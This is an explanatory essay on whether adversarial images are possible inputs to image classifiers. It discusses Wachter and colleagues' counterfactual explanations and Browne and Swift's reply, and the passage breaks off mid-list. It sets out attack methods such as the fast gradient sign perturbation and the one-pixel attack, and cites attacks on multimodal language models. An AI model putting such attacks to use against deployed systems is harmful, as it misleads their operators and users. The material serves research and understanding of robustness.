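# Are adversarial examples possible or impossible inputs to an image classifier?

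## What an adversarial example is and what "possible" could mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually while people still see what was there before. The best-known cases are images. An image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into classes) may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers have argued about its cause and remedy ever since.

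A narrower dispute is about whether adversarial images are possible inputs. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that such images lie slightly outside the "space of real-images" and so do not come from a possible world. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift replied in 2020 that people live among unnatural images all the time. Much of the disagreement depends on what "possible" means, and the word has at least five meanings when applied to an image.

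### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the strength of red, green and blue. An image in the CIFAR-10 collection is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, often take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Such a list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as three numbers fix a point in a room. Pixel space is the set of all these points for images of a given size, including images that don't look like anything.

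A classifier is a function on pixel space that takes an array and returns a score for each class, often as probabilities that add up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a quantity called the loss on a large set of labelled examples. The loss is near zero when the classifier assigns almost all the probability to the true label, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The trained function has a value at every point of pixel space, including images of television static, not just at photographs. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow mentions a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise samples as horses with high confidence.

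Making an adversarial example is like training with the roles swapped. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the image so as to make the loss large. Write x for the original image, y for its true label, L for the loss and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The adversarial example is then

x′ = x + δ, where δ maximises L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition means that no value may change by more than ε. The result must also remain an image, so attacks clip pixel values to the range 0 to 255, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. An attack searches for δ by maximising the loss. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines success as finding a δ within the bound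 for which the most probable class of x + δ differs from the correct one. The same method extends to multimodal models, which take images and answer in sentences. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives a version in which the loss is computed over the words of the correct answer.

Finding the exact maximum is hard for a neural network, but a crude approximation often suffices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed

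δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The sign of the gradient ∇ₓL at each pixel value indicates whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The method keeps only this sign and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. To see why this works, suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. A perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n while the change to each value stays at ε, so many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

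Goodfellow and colleagues showed how large this effect can be even in logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers. Their model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of perturbed ones. The perturbation was large, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, but people read such digits without difficulty.

The panda in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" made the subject famous. A network called GoogLeNet labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the perturbation alone, which looks like coloured static, "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. When the two were added together, the result looked like the same panda, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The largest change to any pixel value, ε, was 0.007 in the network's own units, or about one step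 on the scale from 0 to 255. Goodfellow later explained that the change affected the 32-bit decimal numbers that the network takes in, but was too small to alter the 8-bit version that appeared in print. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would therefore restore the original panda. Later experiments commonly allow ε = 4 or ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, changes that an 8-bit file can store.

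Researchers measure resistance by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly for every perturbation within ε. Nobody can try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images still labelled correctly, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, one CIFAR-10 classifier on the public leaderboard RobustBench scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks but 73.10% when evaluators used a better attack. On the same leaderboard, an ordinary classifier's accuracy falls from 94.78% on clean images to 0.0% at ε = 8, while the best defended classifier's falls from 93.68% to 73.71%. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, with or without clean images.

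*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four adversarially trained classifiers. On ImageNet, the strongest gets 79.7% of clean images right and 62.3% under attack at ε = 4. Malik and colleagues found that LLaVA, an openly available multimodal model, fell from an average accuracy of 54.55% on questions about images to 0 at ε = 8. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows that closed commercial models can also be led to describe something other than what people see. However, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which uses a strict test of success, reports that its best attack succeeds against such models only 3.3% to 15.0% of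 the time.

### Five senses of "possible input"

Someone who calls an image a possible input to a classifier may mean any of the following.

- It is admissible: the array has the right size and its values lie in the allowed range.
- It is recordable: some camera, pointed at some scene, could produce that array.
- It is probable: the array has appreciable probability under the source of the data, the process that supplied the training and test images.
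- It is depictable: the depicted scene, meaning what the image is a picture of, could exist.
- It is presentable: somebody could put the image in front of the classifier.

Admissibility excludes almost nothing. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour image can take 256 values regardless of the others, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, admissible images. By comparison, the observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If ε = 8, each number in a given image can stay the same or change by up to 8 in either direction. That gives up to 17 options per number and up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images within reach. Values close to 0 or 255 have less room to change, but even an all-black image, with 9 options per number, has about 10²⁹³¹ images within reach. Even the largest of these neighbourhoods is only about one part in 10³⁶¹⁸ of pixel space.

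Every adversarial example at ε = 8 lies in a neighbourhood of this kind, along with many harmless variations on the same photograph. Both are admissible, so admissibility does not distinguish them. It settles the dispute only trivially, since an array that failed the test would never reach the classifier. The original panda is a more complicated case because it is admissible for a network that accepts 32-bit decimals but does not exist as a separate 8-bit image.

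Recordability is more demanding, though less so than it first appears. It depends only on an array's pixel values, so an image edited on a computer is recordable if a camera could have produced the same array. The edited image still isn't natural, because a natural image is an unaltered photograph of an actual scene. Camera sensors add random noise to every reading, and two shots of a motionless scene rarely agree in every value. A perturbation of one or two steps is about the size of this noise, so in principle a photograph could contain it by chance.

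If camera noise gave each of 3,072 values an even chance of moving in the required direction, the complete pattern would appear by luck about once in 10⁹²⁵ exposures. But every other complete pattern of ups and downs is just as rare, including those in ordinary photographs, so the rarity of one exact array does not make it unreal. A more useful measure is how often noise produces any pattern that changes the classifier's answer. For small ε, the argument about cancelling pushes suggests that this seldom happens. A camera might also capture the pattern from a print or a screen, without relying on luck, provided that the pattern survives being reproduced and photographed.

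Machine-learning researchers most often understand "possible" in terms of probability. They usually assume, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) sets out, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, which assigns a probability to each region of pixel space. A high test score is then evidence of how a classifier performs in regions where images are common, but little evidence of how it performs elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues placed adversarial examples in those other, low-probability regions. They compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of false fronts, because their good performance on naturally occurring data breaks down at points of low probability.

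Whether an image is possible in this sense depends on the source. A chest X-ray is very improbable among CIFAR-10's small pictures of animals and vehicles, but routine in a hospital archive. Probability also comes in degrees, whereas "possible" is normally yes or no, so anyone who translates probability into possibility has to choose a threshold.

The idea of a data manifold describes the shape of the region where probable images lie. A manifold here is a smooth surface with any number of dimensions. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room, and it fills very little of that room. In this view, natural images lie near a thin sheet in pixel space, because scenes vary in far fewer ways than pixels do. When a dog turns its head, the sun gets lower or the camera moves to the left, thousands of pixel values change together, whereas changing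 the same values independently would produce static. An image is on-manifold if it lies on or near the sheet and off-manifold if it does not.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the sheet has. For the natural images of a single CIFAR-10 class, they got about 10 by one method and about 20 by another, out of 3,072 in pixel space. For ImageNet classes, they got roughly 20 out of 150,528. These figures are rough, and the true number may be a good deal higher, because the second method, which compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives too low an estimate unless the sample is very large. Even so, the sheet would have far fewer dimensions than pixel space unless the true number were at least a hundred times higher.

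The manifold remains an assumption, and its boundary is not sharp. Sensor noise alone moves almost every real photograph slightly off any perfectly thin surface, so "off-manifold" has to mean "further off than photographs usually are". Whether adversarial images are off-manifold in this sense has to be measured, because the definition of an adversarial example doesn't settle it. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε keeps the altered image near the original in pixel space, but the change can still move the image off the manifold or along it.

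Depicted scenes raise a different issue, because an image can exist even if what it shows could not. One can print M. C. Escher's lithographs of endless staircases, photograph them and feed them to a classifier, but no building could match what they show. The adversarial panda is a peculiar array, but it depicts a possible scene, since pandas exist. The scene would still be possible if we accepted the classifier's label, since gibbons exist too. An adversarial example made by slightly perturbing an ordinary photograph therefore shows something about as possible as any image can. If something about it is impossible, it would be the array, or perhaps the relation between the array and the scene, because light from a panda does not normally produce those numbers on a sensor.

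The remaining sense, presentability, matters most for security. Goodfellow grants that adversarial examples "are very unlikely to occur naturally" and adds that they can occur in practice if there is an adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. An input can be improbable under the source of the training images and still be easy to present, because the person presenting it is separate from that source. What someone can present depends on how they reach the classifier. Someone who can feed decimal numbers directly to a network can present the 2014 panda. Someone who can only upload an 8-bit file cannot, but they can present an image with ε = 8. The task is harder still for someone who can only hold a printed sheet up to a camera.

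### Possible and impossible worlds

The dispute over adversarial examples borrows philosophers' vocabulary for possibility. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one of them, and another is the same except that it rained in Oxford this morning. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), used possible worlds to explain what makes an "if … would" sentence true. His first example is "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." This is true if kangaroos topple over in the worlds most like ours where they have no tails. Worlds where tailless kangaroos use crutches don't count, because they differ from ours more than the missing tails require. More exactly, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when some world with both A and B is closer to ours than any world with A and without B.

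Wachter and colleagues borrowed the phrase "closest possible world" for what they call a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. In their standard example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with £45,000. An attacker making an adversarial example also looks for a small change that alters the decision. But Lewis used closeness to mean overall similarity between worlds, while ε measures the largest change to one pixel value, which is a poor guide to that similarity. Moving a camera very slightly leaves the world almost as it was, yet it can change values along every sharp edge in the picture by 100 or more. An adversarial perturbation at ε = 8 changes no value by more than 8, but it may not match any simple change in the scene.

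On Lewis's account, if A could not have been so, every sentence that begins "if A had been so" is true by default. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is mathematically impossible, so there are no worlds where Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had done it, succeeded. It is then true by default that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have turned into a fish. Many philosophers find this unsatisfactory, and some add impossible worlds to the account. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago, who wrote the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the subject and the book *Impossible Worlds* (2019), treat these as ways things could not have been, such as worlds that break the laws of logic or where some contradiction holds. With impossible worlds, one can say that in the closest world where Hobbes squares the circle, he remains a man.

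The claim that adversarial examples are "not from a possible world" is false if "possible" has its philosophical meaning, so it is worth discussing only in another sense. Each adversarial example that researchers have made exists as numbers in a computer, and whatever is actual is possible. An input that strictly required an impossible world would have to contradict itself, like an array whose first value is both 12 and 200.

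In the machine-learning dispute, the phrase has a looser meaning, something like "not realistic". Wachter and colleagues show this by using the word "informally" and putting "possible world" in quotation marks. Their "space of real-images" is closest to the probable region of pixel space, or to the manifold and its surroundings. Replacing the possible world with either of those turns their suggestion into a testable empirical claim, which could be true of only some adversarial examples.

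## The view that adversarial images fall outside every possible world

Wachter and colleagues came to adversarial images through data-protection law. They wanted to know what an organisation should tell someone whom an automated system has turned down, and how this fits the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They think a good explanation helps the person understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. This doesn't require describing how the model works, because it can be enough to state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. They mention possible worlds to warn about one way such statements can go wrong.

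### Explanations as nearby worlds

They define a counterfactual explanation as a pair of claims. The first is that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. The second is that if those variables had instead had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant, the model would have returned p′.

Wachter and colleagues adapted this form from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues use a related condition, under which q explains a person S's belief in p when S would not believe p if q were false. The belief need not be reasonable. If someone trusts an acquaintance more for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust even though it has no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation describes the model,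 whether or not the model's outputs are correct.

Many different changes could reverse a model's decision. The ideal explanation gives the smallest one, and so describes the "closest possible world" in which the model decides otherwise. The authors set variables directly to new values, which they consider closer to Judea Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on a causal model than to the "miracles" that make Lewis's nearby worlds differ from ours. They also want an explanation to describe a situation the person could actually be in, so it might combine a change in income with a change of career.

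The abstract of the 2017 preprint by Wachter and colleagues has "closest possible world", while the abstract in the journal record has "close possible world". The later wording suits the article better, since Wachter and colleagues argue that the smallest change isn't always the most helpful and recommend offering several explanations from different nearby worlds. The remark about adversarial images appears in both versions.

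To find a counterfactual, they look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the desired score and d measures distance. The first term is zero when the altered input gets exactly the desired score, and λ sets how heavily a miss is penalised. The search begins at a random x′, minimises the sum, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, which provide the several explanations that the paper recommends.

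### A counterfactual by another name

The model's weights stay fixed during this search, as they do in an attack on an image classifier. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its class, and Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". The attacks described earlier fix the size of the change and maximise the error, whereas this search fixes the error and minimises the size of the change. Both look for points just across the boundary between two decisions. Wachter and colleagues therefore needed to explain why the sentence about the £45,000 income is informative and the altered panda isn't, and they point to two differences.

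One argument for this view is that the standard attacks use unsuitable measures of distance. Suppose one alteration changes a single variable by 10, and another changes 100 variables by 0.1 each. The absolute changes add up to 10 in both cases, but the squared changes add up to 100 in the first and only 1 in the second. The largest single change is 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An attack that limits squared distance, or the largest change ε, therefore favours faint alterations spread over the whole image.

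Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum of absolute changes, known as the L₁ norm, because minimising it tends to leave most variables unchanged. A person can understand one change to an income but not 150,528 small changes to pixel values. Wachter and colleagues also divide each variable's change by its median absolute deviation, the median distance of its values from their median. A change then counts as large only if that variable rarely varies that much.

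Later work by one of the three lends this argument some support. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) asked why the smallest edit that stops a classifier from labelling an image "bird" doesn't mainly alter the bird. When they added a penalty for changes in the classifier's intermediate layers, the perturbations concentrated on the object, although people still couldn't see them. On 2,000 ImageNet images, boxes drawn around the most altered region failed to match the object 43% of the time, compared with 46% without the penalty. The gain is small, and the researchers had used half of the same images to choose which layers to penalise. Even so, changing the measure of distance made the perturbations somewhat more like explanations, without any test of whether the altered images were real.

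The other difference is in the images themselves. Wachter and colleagues suggest that adversarial images provoke such different responses because they lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". They conclude that coming from a "possible world" is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this "a metaphysical claim". The best reason to take the claim seriously is an experiment that did not involve images.

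### The law students

The experiment uses records of American law students. A small neural network predicts a student's first-year grades from three variables: race, grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and score on the LSAT entrance exam. Race is coded as 0 for white students and 1 for black students. Like other networks trained on these records, this one picked up a bias against black students. The predictions are scaled so that 0 is average. Wachter and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would have given each of five students a prediction of 0.

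With plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0 in the journal version, and the preprint's values included −0.65 and 2.02. These values are meaningless because race was coded as either 0 or 1. The search was then run twice for each student, once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and the closer result was kept. The results for the fifth student, who was white and had a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, illustrate what the search returned under each distance measure.

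| Measure of distance | Race free to take any value | Race held at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes | GPA 2.9, LSAT 18.4, race −1.0 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6, race 0 |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 2.8, LSAT 28.1, race −0.4 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1, race 0 |
| Absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation | GPA 2.7, LSAT 35.8, race 0.1 | GPA 2.7, LSAT 34.9, race 0 |

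Holding race at 0 or 1 removes the meaningless race values, but with plain squared distance it produces a GPA of 8.4 for this student and −1.6 for another, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. Changing the distance measure brings the GPAs back to ordinary values, but still produces fractional or negative values for race wherever race is free to vary. Only both changes together give a sensible answer for every student. For the fifth student, the answer is that an LSAT score of 34.9 would have led to an average prediction.

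The first student's figures show why the search returned a meaningless answer. That answer changes GPA by 0.1 and race by 0.3, a squared distance of about 0.1. The sensible answer, which lowers the LSAT score from 39 to 34, has a squared distance of 25. The network saw only races of 0 and 1 during training, so no example determined what it should return at 0.3, and that point was very close to the student's original data under the distance measure used.

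The strongest case for the possible-worlds view is that most of pixel space is far from any training image, so attacks on image classifiers may well end up in regions where the data never constrained the classifier. On this account, the altered panda is like a student whose race is recorded as −1.0, an input that could not occur in any possible world.

### Which rule an adversarial image breaks

A race of −1.0 is clearly an impossible input because it breaks a stated rule, and anyone can check this without running the network. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, shows how to build such rules into the search. In one set of credit records, the entry for months since the last missed payment holds either a number of months or one of the codes −7, −8 and −9. The code −9 means that no credit record exists. Russell splits the entry into a number and a set of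 on-off switches, requires exactly one switch to be on, and limits the number to its proper range. Every answer then corresponds to a valid record. Rerunning the search for each combination of codes, as in the law-student experiment, would have taken about four million runs.

Russell also found that the recommended distance measure doesn't work for race. The formula divides by the median absolute deviation, which is always zero for a variable with only two values. Russell used a scaled standard deviation instead.

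Even with all these rules in place, a valid record can be unlikely. One of Russell's later explanations breaks no rule, but it would require an applicant's oldest account to be 803 months old (almost 67 years) instead of 88. The paper lists this explanation only for completeness.

An adversarial image saved as an ordinary file obeys the rules on size and pixel range. If it breaks a rule, that rule must be about how pixel values go together, and Wachter and colleagues don't state such a rule. They suggest "informally" that adversarial images fall outside every possible world, and they call for more research into how to characterise natural images before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

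The journal version cites only one work in support of the suggestion, Dube's *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018), which is later than the 2017 preprint. For each class, Dube distinguishes the region of pixel space containing all the images that really belong to the class from the region containing all the images that the trained network assigns to it. The central result concerns the network's region. If that region were a ball of radius R in n dimensions, a point chosen at random inside it would lie on average only R/(n + 1) from the surface. With 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of such points would be within a thousandth of the radius from the surface. Almost every image in the region would then be close to the edge, where the network's answer changes.

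This edge is different from the one Wachter and colleagues need. By Dube's definitions, a perturbed picture that still shows a panda has left the network's panda region but remains in the true one, which is nearly the reverse of falling outside the space of real images. Dube also says that the exact shape of the true regions is an open problem, and that the point at which an altered picture of a cat stops being one may be a matter of opinion.

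Elliott and colleagues, including Russell, repeat the criticism that adversarial images lie off the manifold, but they also acknowledge that describing the manifold has proved "extremely challenging" for anything beyond handwritten digits. Methods that confine perturbations to the manifold need a program that can generate plausible images, and Elliott and colleagues considered this out of reach for ImageNet pictures at the time. They say the 2017 proposal, which Russell also co-wrote, avoids the problem by "naïvely ignoring the requirement that the world is plausible".

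### What the view explains and what it assumes

The view gives a good account of why adversarial perturbations make poor explanations. Telling a student that a GPA of 8.4 would have produced a better prediction doesn't help, and neither does a list of invisible pixel changes. Researchers have since made plausibility a standard requirement for counterfactual explanations. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a plausible counterfactual as one that comes from the data manifold and is therefore achievable in real life. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), adversarial images often meet the other two main requirements, changing the decision and staying close to the original, but are not plausible.

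In this later work, "possible" has mostly come to mean "probable". *P²CE* (2026) still uses the phrase "closest world", but its example of an implausible explanation is one that requires a young person to have large investments, which is uncommon but does happen.

*P²CE* goes further and dismisses absurd scenarios as containing no relevant information about the model. That is hard to reconcile with the original definition, under which an explanation describes what the model would do, however foolish. The law-school network would have given the fifth student an average score at a race of about −1.0, which shows that its bias continues beyond the values in the data. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) points out that a model can have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. Discarding the implausible ones improves the explanations but does not make the model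 less vulnerable.

Lying outside the space of real images can't be enough to make an image fool a classifier. If that space is a thin manifold, random noise of the same size as an adversarial change should also push a photograph off it, yet such noise seldom changes the classifier's answer. The direction of the change must matter as well.

Finally, the view assumes that the space of real images has a boundary that someone can describe. The codebook defines that boundary for race, but researchers have had to estimate it for photographs. Elliott and colleagues list attempts that used, for example, prototypes or autoencoders (networks trained to compress data and rebuild it). The estimate has to be independent of the classifier's mistakes. Otherwise "slightly outside" could apply to any image that fools a classifier, and calling the image unreal would only repeat that the classifier got it wrong.

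## The view that they are possible because made images belong to the world

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for treating adversarial images differently from counterfactual explanations, one about distance measures and one about possible worlds. Browne and Swift reject both and give their own reason, which concerns what the numbers in an input mean.

### Changing a single pixel

Browne and Swift agree that a change spread over a whole image makes a poor explanation, since people expect an explanation to pick out a few causes. But they deny that a distance measure favouring sparser changes would fix the problem, citing an attack that alters only one pixel.

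Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) introduced this attack in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. The attacker may choose any one pixel and give it any colour, so each candidate is five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The search starts from 400 random candidates, combines them into new ones and keeps those that fool the classifier best. It uses only the probabilities that the classifier returns, so the attacker doesn't need to know the weights.

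Su and colleagues tested three networks on two versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the attack changed the network's answer for an image, and how often recolouring random pixels did, with 100 random tries per image.

| Network | Attack, Kaggle version | Attack, original version | Random changes, Kaggle version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 49.70% |
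| Network in network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 41.72% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 15.57% |

Browne and Swift write that changing one pixel is enough "in the majority of cases". This is true only of the version of the CIFAR-10 dataset from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. That version includes images that someone has rotated, clipped, blurred or given a few bad pixels, and Su and colleagues also kept images that the networks already misclassified. On the original version, they used only correctly classified images, and the attack failed at least about two thirds of the time. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 16.04% of 150 images against AlexNet, an early network.

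The lower figure for ImageNet is consistent with later work. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and concluded that the weakness is greater in small images and shallow networks, where each pixel has more influence. They also complain that the field relies too heavily on toy benchmarks.

However, Browne and Swift's argument doesn't depend on a majority. If a sparse change can fool a classifier without being informative, sparseness isn't enough to make a change an explanation. Su and colleagues got one network to assign a picture of a dog to each of the other nine classes, with almost 100% confidence, by varying how they recoloured a single pixel. A viewer can see which pixel changed and still have no idea why the network now classifies the dog as a truck.

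The one-pixel change is also small by the measure that Wachter and colleagues prefer, the sum of absolute changes. Against the first network in the table, it moved each of the pixel's three colour values by 123 steps on average, or about 369 steps in total. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8 adds up to 24,576 steps, about 67 times as much. (This leaves out the scaling by median absolute deviation.)

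Wachter and colleagues could accept all this. In their law-student experiment, a better distance measure wasn't enough on its own either, so the argument has to depend more on the claim about possible worlds.

### Crafted images and common ones

Browne and Swift call that claim "distinctly unsatisfying". They ask whether we should regard an image as impossible because someone crafted or manipulated it, and note that people live among "a proliferation of unnatural images". They add that printed adversarial images still fool classifiers when photographed with low-quality cameras, and that somebody may deliberately plant such images for a classifier to encounter.

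It is hard to dispute that crafted images are possible, since retouched portraits and cartoons exist just as untouched portraits do. If adversarial images are impossible, it must be because of some feature that other edited pictures lack.

Evidence on how common unnatural images are comes mainly from training collections. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) that ImageNet's collectors had instructions to gather "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Collections taken straight from the web have no such filter. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 random images from one of these by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest, about 200 million in all. They call a picture a rendition if it has flat or simplified textures, as most sketches, paintings and graphics do.

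| Collection | Natural | Ambiguous | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M (from the web) | 60.74% | 25.41% | 13.86% |
| ImageNet training set | 89.20% | 9.62% | 1.18% |

With a much stricter threshold, the classifiers still found about 16 million renditions in the web collection, or 7.90% of it. The ambiguous group includes collages and pictures that are mostly text. The "natural" group includes high-quality computer renderings and photographs with minor filters, so the share of unaltered photographs is probably below 60%.

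These images come from a collection published in 2021, before AI image generators were in wide use. A related collection, LAION-5B, contains 5.86 billion pairs of images and captions from web pages, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). The available counts of generated images cover particular places and do not give their share of all images online. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that users posted over 40 million AI-made images on the platform CivitAI in 2023 and 2024. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes 2,884 generated images gathered in 2025 through fact-checking articles, so these images were in circulation and had attracted attention.

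AI-generated text is easier to measure than AI-generated pictures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026, though the share for pictures could be quite different. People also can't reliably tell by eye which pictures are AI-generated. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which participants did only slightly better than guessing.

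So Browne and Swift are right about the proliferation, and it has grown since they wrote. Tests on drawings show more clearly what this means for classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 30,000 renditions, such as embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys, that depict 200 ImageNet classes, and called the set ImageNet-R. A standard network, ResNet-50, mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), Wang, Ge and colleagues made a similar test set, ImageNet-Sketch, because they thought networks relied too much on texture and too little on overall shape. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), it contains 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

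Newer models do much better on such pictures, mainly because their training data includes many of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, on 57 million natural images. Its average accuracy over seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, was 21.98%. When they trained it instead on a random sample of the same size from the web collection, its accuracy on renditions was 40.66%, and its accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

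A cartoon of a lighthouse is an unfamiliar input to a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the classifier will often get it wrong. The usual conclusion is that the training set was narrow, not that the cartoon comes from no possible world. ImageNet was narrowed deliberately. If the "space of real-images" means the kind of image a classifier learned from, the boundary of that space depends partly on the instructions given to annotators.

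But renditions fool classifiers less often than adversarial attacks can. ResNet-50 still labels 36.1% of the renditions correctly, when guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%, whereas attacks can bring an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. Adversarial training, which makes networks more resistant to attacks, also didn't help with renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a network adversarially trained at ε = 4, and its error on renditions was 68.6%, slightly higher than the ordinary network's. The abundance of drawings shows that unnatural images are possible inputs in general, but it isn't evidence that adversarial perturbations are common, or that they resemble drawings in any way that matters to a classifier.

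### The Penrose triangle

Like Escher's staircases, the Penrose triangle is a real picture of an impossible thing. Lionel and Roger Penrose published it in 1958. It is a drawing of three straight bars joined in a loop, where each bar appears to meet the other two at right angles. To see why no such object exists, replace the bars with arrows a, b and c that run head to tail around the loop. The loop closes only if a + b + c = 0. But for three arrows at right angles to one another, Pythagoras's theorem gives

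|a + b + c|² = |a|² + |b|² + |c|²,

which is greater than zero. The loop can't close, although anyone can draw it on a sheet of paper.

The argument from made images therefore shows that the images are possible, but not that the scenes they depict are. In the case of the law students, someone could likewise type −1.0 into the race field of a student's record, save the file and give it to the network. That record would belong to the world as fully as any printed picture, but it still wouldn't describe a possible student, and Wachter and colleagues cared about the student. If being made were enough to count as possible, the fractional and negative races would count as possible too.

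This supports Wachter and colleagues' position less than one might expect. The record with a race of −1.0 and the Penrose triangle both describe something that could not exist, but the altered panda image still depicts a panda. "Impossible" must therefore mean something else if it applies to ordinary adversarial examples.

A sculpture in East Perth, Australia, looks like a Penrose triangle from one spot. Its bars don't form a closed loop, but the two loose ends line up from there. An unaltered photograph taken from that spot is a natural image of an actual scene, even though viewers see an object that could not exist. A camera can therefore take a picture of something impossible, as long as a possible object sends the same light to the lens.

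Browne and Swift make a similar argument about printing. An unaltered photograph of a printed adversarial image of a panda is a natural image of a sheet of paper. If the photograph fools a classifier, then some images that fool classifiers are natural. But this doesn't show that light from a live panda could have produced the original file, and the photograph's pixel values won't exactly match the file's.

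### What an attacker can present

Browne and Swift also argue that researchers must take planted images seriously, whether or not such images are possible "without contrivance". This shifts the focus from the image to the person supplying it, as security researchers had already done. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. In their view, what matters is "that an adversary supplied it, not that the example itself is somehow special".

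What counts as an input then depends on what the attacker is free to do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker may make visible changes as long as the content survives. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because the viewers will put up with it.
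- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may present anything that looks genuine to a bystander, like a banned visitor who walks past guards in disguise.
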